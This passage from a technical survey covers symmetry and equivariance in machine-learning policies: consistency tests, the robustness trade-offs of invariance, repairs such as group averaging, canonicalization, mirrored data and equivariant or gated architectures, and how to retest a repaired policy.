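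Making a real policy symmetric could change its average weakness, though, so this example doesn't show whether the policy becomes safer. Running the ring attack in all eight orientations, with KataGo's averaging and random turning switched off, would test this directly.

### What consistency is good for

The strongest practical benefit is generalization to situations missing from the training data. The two-armed robots described earlier failed every mirrored task without symmetry and succeeded at most of them with it. In *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024), a legged robot had to deal with left-handed and right-handed doors, and an equivariant policy trained on only one kind consistently outperformed one trained on both.

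Consistency also matters when no answer is clearly right. If reordering the teams in a menu changes which team gets a customer's request, whoever writes the menu has an influence that nobody intended. Similarly, a contestant may gain an advantage because a model judge reads their entry first.

Consistency tests can reveal errors even when the correct answers are unavailable. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts a 50% chance that a football team will win the World Cup but only a 40% chance that it will survive the group stage. The team can't win without surviving the group stage, so at least one forecast must be off by at least 5 percentage points. They also found that GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after they added crimes to the suspect's record. These checks use the same reasoning as symmetry tests, although the relations they check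 aren't symmetries.

### Ignoring differences that matter

A policy can be too consistent. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of error in neural networks: reacting to changes that don't matter, and failing to react to changes that do. Symmetry tests detect only the first kind.

Training a model to ignore changes that don't matter can make it more likely to miss changes that do. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reports that classifiers trained to ignore small pixel changes were easier to fool with changes that altered what the picture showed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found the same effect even when the training covered only very small changes.

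These results are about pixel distance, which is a poor guide to whether two pictures mean the same thing. An exact symmetry never changes the correct answer, so a policy can't respect it too much. The risk comes from rules that are only roughly true, such as "paraphrases are equivalent" or "colour is irrelevant". A driving policy that ignores colour would pass a test of the second rule but run red lights. Testers can catch this by adding pairs of inputs for which the action must change, such as the same junction with a green light and a red one. The robot arm that never moves would also fail a test of this kind.

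### Invariance and small attacks

Some researchers argue that even a correct symmetry can make a network more fragile. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two images of d pixels, each with a single dot on a grey background (0). The dot is white (+1) in one image and black (−1) in the other. If both dots are in the same place, the images are a distance of 2 apart, and a linear classifier can put its boundary at a distance of 1 from each.

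A shift-invariant linear classifier must give the same label wherever the dot is, so it can use only the sum of all the pixels. That sum is 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one. In an image with d pixels, lowering every pixel by 1/d brings the white dot's sum to the boundary at zero and moves the image a distance of only 1/√d. For a 28 by 28 image, each pixel changes by about 0.0013, and the distance is 0.036 instead of 1. Certain very wide convolutional networks provably learn this boundary, and trained networks of ordinary size behaved similarly.

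The fragility in this example comes from combining invariance with a linear boundary, not from invariance alone. A classifier that compares an image with every possible white-dot and black-dot image and assigns the label of the nearest one is also shift-invariant, but it is much harder to fool. The closest two such images with different labels are √2 apart, so an attacker would have to move an image by about 0.71 to change its label.

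Results from experiments on real images are mixed. Singla and colleagues found that fully connected networks resisted attacks better than shift-invariant ones on several data sets, although the two kinds of network differ in more than their symmetry. In *Can We Have It All?*, Kamath, Deshpande and Venkata (2021) prove that, in a simple statistical setting, robustness to rotations and shifts trades off against robustness to pixel changes. To improve both together, they propose training on gradually harder examples of each kind of change.

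By contrast, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that rotation-equivariant networks were much harder to fool with geometric changes. Wang, Uddin and colleagues also report better resistance to pixel attacks, but only for some designs. On corrupted images under the weakest attack, an ordinary network scored 7.3% on average. One network with some equivariant layers scored 13.6%, while three others scored between 2.8% and 3.0%. Architectural details seem to matter at least as much as symmetry. All these studies tested image classifiers, so their relevance to policies is uncertain.

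### Equivariance error and task success

There is little evidence that equivariance error predicts success in real tasks, though it would be useful if it did, because the error is much easier to measure. Across the three versions of the robot policy in *EquiVLA*, success on the main benchmark rose as the error fell. But three systems would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and these versions differed in more than symmetry.

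Other results show that the connection can be loose. In the study with doors, an ordinary policy was four times as asymmetric as one trained with mirrored data and eight times as asymmetric as an equivariant one, yet it still succeeded fairly often. Wang compared an equivariant and an ordinary prediction model on a task in which a robot pushes a block. The equivariant model predicted movements in unfamiliar directions far better, but the robot succeeded in those directions in 46% of runs with the equivariant model and 43% with the ordinary one, with 150 runs each. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 14 percentage points. Wang suggests that the task's standard for success was too low, because the block only had to end up near the goal, in any orientation.

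Policies that respect more symmetries don't always succeed more often. *Canonical Policy* (2025) compared robot policies that respect all three-dimensional rotations with ones that respect only turns about the vertical axis. Over 12 tasks, the first kind averaged 56.0% success and the second 58.3%. Nguyen and colleagues trained agents on a driving task and then made the task less symmetric by moving one region away from the centre. Equivariant agents did better than ordinary ones when the shift was small and worse when it was large, although their equivariance error was zero throughout. But when Wang, Park and colleagues tilted or rolled the camera in simple control tasks, equivariant policies still ended with slightly higher rewards than ordinary ones.

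A model's rank can also depend on which symmetry the test uses. In the chess study by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was far more consistent than Grok 4.1 Fast when the notation changed, but less consistent when the board was rotated.

Nobody appears to have measured equivariance error and task success across a large set of independently trained policies. A study would need about 30 policies to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5. It would also have to separate symmetry from general competence, because longer training can improve both. The correlation may well be weak, since even a robot policy's training loss often correlates poorly with its success, as *CoinRobot* (2025) notes. Until someone runs such a study, testers who want a policy's success rate have to measure it directly.

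## Repairing an asymmetric policy and testing it again

The smallest repair for a policy that fails a symmetry test is to wrap code around the existing network. A larger one is to retrain the network, and the largest is to replace it with a network of a different design.

| Remedy | What changes | Exactly equivariant? | Network runs per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over the group | Code around the network | Yes, with the whole group | One per transformation |
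| Turning the input to a standard pose | Code around the network | Yes, except where the pose is ambiguous | One |
| Mirrored training data or a penalty | The weights | No | One |
| Equivariant architecture | The whole network | Yes | One, often slower |
| Partly equivariant architecture | The whole network | No, by design | One, plus any gate |

### Averaging over the group

The group average of a policy's mapped-back outputs, used earlier to measure asymmetry, can also replace the policy:

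π̄(s) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹π(gs),

where |G| is the number of transformations. Theile, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Ensembles and Regularization for Reinforcement Learning in Map-based Path Planning*, prove that this is equivariant when π outputs probabilities. The same proof works for any output on which the transformations act linearly:

1. Replace s by hs, for any h in the group. The average becomes (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹π(ghs).
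2. Write k = gh. As g runs through the group, so does k, and g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹.
3. The sum is now (1/|G|) Σ hk⁻¹π(ks). Since h is linear, it moves outside the sum, which leaves hπ̄(s).

Step 2 requires that applying two transformations in a row give exactly the same result as applying their combination. The image rotations that Liu and colleagues learned from data meet this requirement only approximately, so averaging over them gives approximate symmetry.

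Averaging also cannot raise the average loss, under three conditions. The loss ℓ must be convex, so that the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. It must stay the same when output and target are transformed together. And a transformed state with its transformed target must be as likely as the original pair. Then, for a target y,

ℓ(π̄(s), y) ≤ (1/|G|) Σ ℓ(g⁻¹π(gs), y) = (1/|G|) Σ ℓ(π(gs), gy).

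Averaged over all states, each term on the right equals the old policy's average loss, so the new policy's average loss is no higher. For squared loss, the average falls by exactly the equivariance error in the earlier decomposition.

Averaging a policy with its mirror image can lower its average loss but make it worse at its task. Suppose a gripper policy is exact on the left of a table and 10 millimetres off on the right. The averaged policy is 5 millimetres off on both sides, and its mean squared error falls from 50 to 25 square millimetres. But if the gripper drops anything it misses by more than 3 millimetres, its success rate falls from 50% to zero.

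Tasks with two good answers cause a similar failure. If a policy always steers a car right around a post, its group average steers the car straight into the post, as shown earlier.

Averaging probabilities instead of angles fixes this, because the car then swerves left or right with probability one half each. The software can sample from the averaged distribution with a single network run by drawing one g at random, running the policy on gs and mapping the action back. It should keep the same g for the whole rollout, because redrawing it at each step may make the car turn left and then right. If the task is symmetric, each rollout is then a transformed copy of a rollout by the old policy, so the expected return from s is the mean of the old policy's expected returns over the orbit of s. The new policy therefore does equally well from every state in an orbit, but its average return over the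 orbit is the same as before.

Many robot policies use diffusion or flow matching to refine random noise into an action. Li and colleagues note that diffusion can represent several valid actions, whereas ordinary regression towards one best action can't. *EfficientFlow* (Chang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) proves that a flow policy's action distribution is equivariant if the starting noise has no preferred direction and the network that supplies the velocity at each step is equivariant. Averaging an ordinary network's velocities over the group meets the second condition but doesn't fix the car's steering. If the old policy always moves the noise towards +15 degrees, its mirror image moves it towards −15, and the averaged velocities move it to zero.

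It is a mistake to try to repair a policy by averaging its rotated outputs without also rotating its inputs. If the policy moves the gripper horizontally by (0.03, 0.01) metres, the four quarter turns of that movement add up to zero, leaving only the height, twist and gripper opening. Choi, Kim and Han (2026) use this cancellation deliberately in *SymVD*. Their large teacher policy takes its images from a fixed front camera, so they cannot simply rotate its input. Instead, they use the teacher to supervise only the remaining components of a small equivariant student, which learns the horizontal direction by reinforcement learning.

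Averaging is practical only for small groups. Averaging over all orderings of a ten-option menu takes 3,628,800 runs of the policy. Averaging over the ten rotations of the list takes only ten runs, but the averaged policy is guaranteed to be symmetric only under those rotations, not under other reorderings such as a swap of two neighbouring options.

### Turning the input to a standard pose

Canonicalization needs only one run. For each state, a rule picks a transformation h(s) that brings it to a standard pose, and the policy becomes

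π_c(s) = h(s)⁻¹π(h(s)s).

A state and its rotated copy have the same standard pose, so the network receives the same input for both, and only the final rotation back to the original pose differs. The developer can choose the standard pose that the policy handles best. If the gripper policy above always acts on the left-hand version of the scene, its error is 0 on both sides.

The weakness of using a standard pose is that the action can jump where that pose is ambiguous. Suppose the rule turns the scene about its centre until the first object lies to the right. The scene stays as it is if the object is 1 millimetre right of the centre, but turns by 180 degrees if the object is 1 millimetre left. An asymmetric network may give unrelated outputs for these two inputs, so a shift of 2 millimetres, or a little sensor noise, can change the action completely.

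A better rule for choosing the standard pose can't remove the jump. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no continuous choice of standard pose exists for rotations of a set of points if there are at least as many points as dimensions. The same holds for reorderings of points in two or more dimensions. Shifts don't force a jump, because software can subtract the first point's position from every point.

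Their solution is to average over several poses, with weights that change smoothly with the input. For ten distinct points in a plane, at most 18 weighted orderings can keep the result continuous, whereas an unweighted average needs all 3,628,800. But averaging actions brings back the problem of the car and the post, where the action should jump. Software can produce that jump by flipping each scene so that the post is on the left, letting the policy swerve right, and flipping the action back.

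A robot's hardware can supply the standard pose. In *A Practical Guide for Incorporating Symmetry in Diffusion Policy*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) mount the camera on the gripper and express commands relative to the gripper's current pose. If the gripper and all the objects turn together, neither the picture nor the relative command changes. The policy is therefore equivariant with any network that doesn't also receive the gripper's position in the room. Their policies do receive it, because it is useful, so the symmetry is only approximate. The method also doesn't cover turning an object under a stationary gripper, because that changes the picture.

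### Mirrored data and penalties

A developer can retrain the policy on transformed copies of the data without changing its architecture. In imitation learning, the developer transforms each observation together with the demonstrated action. In reinforcement learning, *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain* gives each mirrored state and action the same estimated value as the original. Neither method guarantees symmetry, especially in states unlike the training data.

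Adding mirrored records also requires care with some training algorithms, such as the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO weights each recorded action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected it. Before any update, this ratio should be 1. The earlier cart-pole policy pushes right with probability 0.80 in one state and makes the matching push with probability 0.65 in the mirrored state. If a developer adds the mirrored record but keeps 0.80 as the denominator, the ratio starts at 0.65/0.80 = 0.81, as if the policy had already changed. Theile and colleagues avoid this by using the group-averaged policy to choose actions during training, so each update trains the network on every orientation of the state.

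A symmetry penalty adds a term such as

λ‖π(gs) − gπ(s)‖²

to the training loss, where λ sets its strength. Mittal and colleagues cite earlier work, in which such a loss was often more effective than mirrored data and about as good as a special architecture. A small λ leaves some asymmetry, while a large one can distract from the task. The penalized walking policy described earlier still had an error of 0.082 radians.

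Sign and direction errors are easy to make here. For a mirror, a developer can also write the penalty as ‖π(s) − gπ(gs)‖², because a mirror is its own inverse. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* warns that this form fails for most rotations. For a quarter turn, the penalty is zero when the action turns clockwise while the scene turns anticlockwise, so it trains the robot to move the wrong way.

Penalizing the critic for giving mirrored states different values can make its estimates wrong, because a policy that is still asymmetric may earn different returns in those states. Theile and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to the value of the averaged policy, which is invariant in a symmetric task.

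### Equivariant architectures

A network built from equivariant layers is exactly symmetric for any weights. However, it can use only certain kinds of layers, usually has to be trained from scratch, and often makes decisions more slowly. EquiVLA, for example, takes 194 milliseconds per step, compared with 64 for the model it was built on. Speed also depends on how many steps a policy needs to turn noise into an action. *EfficientFlow*, which is also equivariant, needs far fewer steps than an earlier equivariant diffusion policy, so it generates actions 19.9 to 56.1 times faster.

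Developers can also make only part of the network equivariant. Wang, Hu and colleagues used an equivariant image encoder with an ordinary diffusion network, and their project page reports performance comparable to fully equivariant designs. When the encoder is pretrained, they keep its weights and average its features over rotated images. The ordinary network after the encoder can still break the symmetry, so this design may do well at the task but fail a strict symmetry test.

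Exact symmetry is a flaw when the task is not symmetric. If a worn motor responds more strongly in one direction, an equivariant policy that cannot sense the wear must still command matching torques in both directions.

### When the task is only partly symmetric

Park, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Equivariance in Reinforcement Learning*, loosen the equivariance constraint throughout the network. An equivariant layer uses the same filters in every orientation, while their relaxed layer combines several such filters using weights that can differ between orientations. If the weights start equal across orientations, the layer starts exactly equivariant, and training can make them differ where that fits the data better.

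They tested the best policy from each method in 50 runs on simulated tasks with camera images, including Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) and Reacher (a two-joint arm that has to touch a target).

| Task | Relaxed | Exactly equivariant | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 389 | 522 | 309 |
| Acrobot, gravity tilted | 471 | 382 | 358 |
| Cart-pole | 876 | 881 | 881 |
| Cart-pole, actions repeated in one region | 859 | 749 | 855 |
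| Reacher | 903 | 950 | 519 |
| Reacher, actions reversed in some regions | 757 | 707 | 243 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the extra freedom does not hurt performance when the task is symmetric, but the first row suggests that it sometimes does. The relaxed network clearly beat both alternatives only on Acrobot with tilted gravity. On the altered cart-pole task, the ordinary network did almost equally well, and on the altered Reacher, the 95% intervals of the two symmetric methods overlap. In a stock-trading test, the relaxed network returned 12.0% a year and the exact one 10.3%, but those intervals overlap too. Holding equal amounts of each stock returned 10.4%.

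Chang and colleagues instead keep the symmetry exact where it holds and drop it where it breaks. They train an equivariant value network Q_E and an ordinary one Q_N, with a gate λ that is 0 or 1:

Q(s, a) = (1 − λ(s, a)) Q_E(s, a) + λ(s, a) Q_N(s, a).

The gate learns from the two next-state predictors described earlier. If their predictions for a state-action pair differ by an unusually large amount, the pair is labeled "broken". A second gate, for the policy, takes only the state as input and is trained to switch to the ordinary network if any action in that state appears broken.

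With a gate, only the broken pairs it doesn't flag count towards the earlier bound on the value gap. In the grid-world example with one blocked move, the bound was 135. Flagging only the blocked move lowers it to 45. The bound stays above zero because the averaged task also gives each of the three free moves a success rate of 0.75 instead of 1. Flagging all four moves lowers the bound to zero.

In their grid world, the gated learner matched the strictly equivariant one without obstacles, and its lead over the other methods grew as they added obstacles. Results on simulated robots were more varied:

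- On Ant, a four-legged walker, the gated learner was clearly the best.
- On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it learned fastest, but ordinary training ended slightly higher.
- On Swimmer, the nearly symmetric task mentioned earlier, the gated learner ended slightly below the strictly equivariant and relaxed ones.
- On a simple reaching task, the gated, strictly equivariant and relaxed learners performed similarly.
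- On a harder reaching task with a UR5e arm, the strictly equivariant and relaxed learners became unstable or collapsed, while the gated one earned the most reward.

The relaxed learner in these tests was adapted from Park and colleagues' method, so its collapse is only weak evidence against the original. The gate needs extra networks and training time, its threshold depends on how common the breaks are, and it helps little where the symmetry breaks almost everywhere.

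### Data and computing cost

Symmetry helps a great deal when demonstrations are scarce, but recent evidence doesn't show that it has to be built into the architecture. *Equivariant Diffusion Policy* (Wang, Hart and colleagues) reports average success 21.9% higher than an ordinary diffusion policy's on 12 tasks from MimicGen, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. *Pix2Act* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) reached a higher average than the equivariant policy on ten MimicGen tasks by training on rotated data instead. Its policy draws the gripper's future path in the image from each of two gripper cameras, so rotating an image and its path together gives a correct new training example.

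With 100 demonstrations per task, Pix2Act averaged 75.2% success. The equivariant diffusion policy averaged 63.1% with a 3D reconstruction of the scene and 53.6% with images, while the ordinary diffusion policy averaged 28.3%. The 3D version beat Pix2Act on two of the ten tasks. These results show that a policy without strict built-in symmetry can outperform an equivariant one when data are limited. However, Pix2Act also used different cameras, a different action representation and a new network, so its 12-point lead over the best equivariant policy doesn't establish whether augmentation works better than an equivariant architecture.

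Wang, Hu and colleagues also argue for simplicity. Their method used a single gripper camera and performed about as well as the equivariant policy that needed four cameras to reconstruct the scene. For a team with a working diffusion policy, relative commands and a gripper camera are probably the first things to try.

### Built-in symmetry at large scale

Sceptics argue that large networks can learn symmetries from data, so restricting the architecture only makes training slower. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* that two prominent scientific models, one for protein folding and one for the shapes of molecules, dropped equivariant designs for this sort of reason. A further argument in robotics is that most large pretrained models aren't equivariant, and an equivariant network usually can't reuse their weights.

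Brehmer and colleagues tested the claim by training an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict how colliding rigid objects move. With limited data, the equivariant model was better, but training the ordinary one on transformed copies closed the gap after enough passes through the data. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model's error was lower by a similar factor at every amount of training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) finds that equivariance matters more as models grow, for networks that predict forces on atoms.

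Comparing the models by operation count makes the equivariant one look somewhat more efficient than it is in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but two models with equal counts could differ up to tenfold in actual training time, and the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. Their largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ operations, is also small, since one current data-centre GPU can perform that many in less than a day. Both studies concern physical predictions with exact symmetries and a single right answer, whereas a policy may have to work with slanted cameras and worn motors, and several actions may be good. The studies are good evidence that scale alone doesn't make built-in symmetry useless, but they don't show that a developer should give up a strong pretrained policy to get it.

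*SymVD* uses both by training an equivariant student with a pretrained teacher, OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters. The student earned more reward than the teacher on the two tasks tested, but it also learned from its own trials, so the improvement can't all be credited to symmetry.

### The retest

The repaired policy needs a test on new states, because training on mirrored copies of the failed cases will make those cases pass. A rotated copy of a training scene isn't new either, so the tester should hold out whole orbits and, for robots, whole rollouts.

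The test rotations need finer steps than the repair used, because a policy averaged over quarter turns may still fail at 30 degrees. Its error at 120 degrees is the same as at 30, because the extra quarter turn rotates both outputs being compared by the same amount. The tester therefore needs to try only angles between 0 and 90 degrees. If the repair is exact for the full group, a symmetry test checks only the surrounding code, such as preprocessing, motor limits and tie-breaking.

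The tester should also check performance on the original task and report results for the original orientation separately, because the averaged gripper policy would pass any symmetry test while dropping everything. The tester can use the paired comparison described earlier, setting the largest acceptable decrease in success rate in advance. Suppose that limit is 5 percentage points, the two policies are equally good, and their outcomes differ in a tenth of the runs. About 250 paired runs would give an 80% chance of ruling out a larger decrease with 95% confidence.

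These runs should use the real control rate, because running the network eight times per decision may make a robot react too late. They should also include realistic sensor noise. In Park and colleagues' ball-in-cup task with tilted gravity, the exactly equivariant policy's score fell from 966 on clean images to 0 on noisy ones, while the relaxed policy's score fell from 969 to 888.

Equivariance error is a fair measure of a partly equivariant policy only where the task is symmetric. Near the obstacle or the joint limit, the policy ought to break the symmetry, so the tester should compare its returns with those of the old policy instead.
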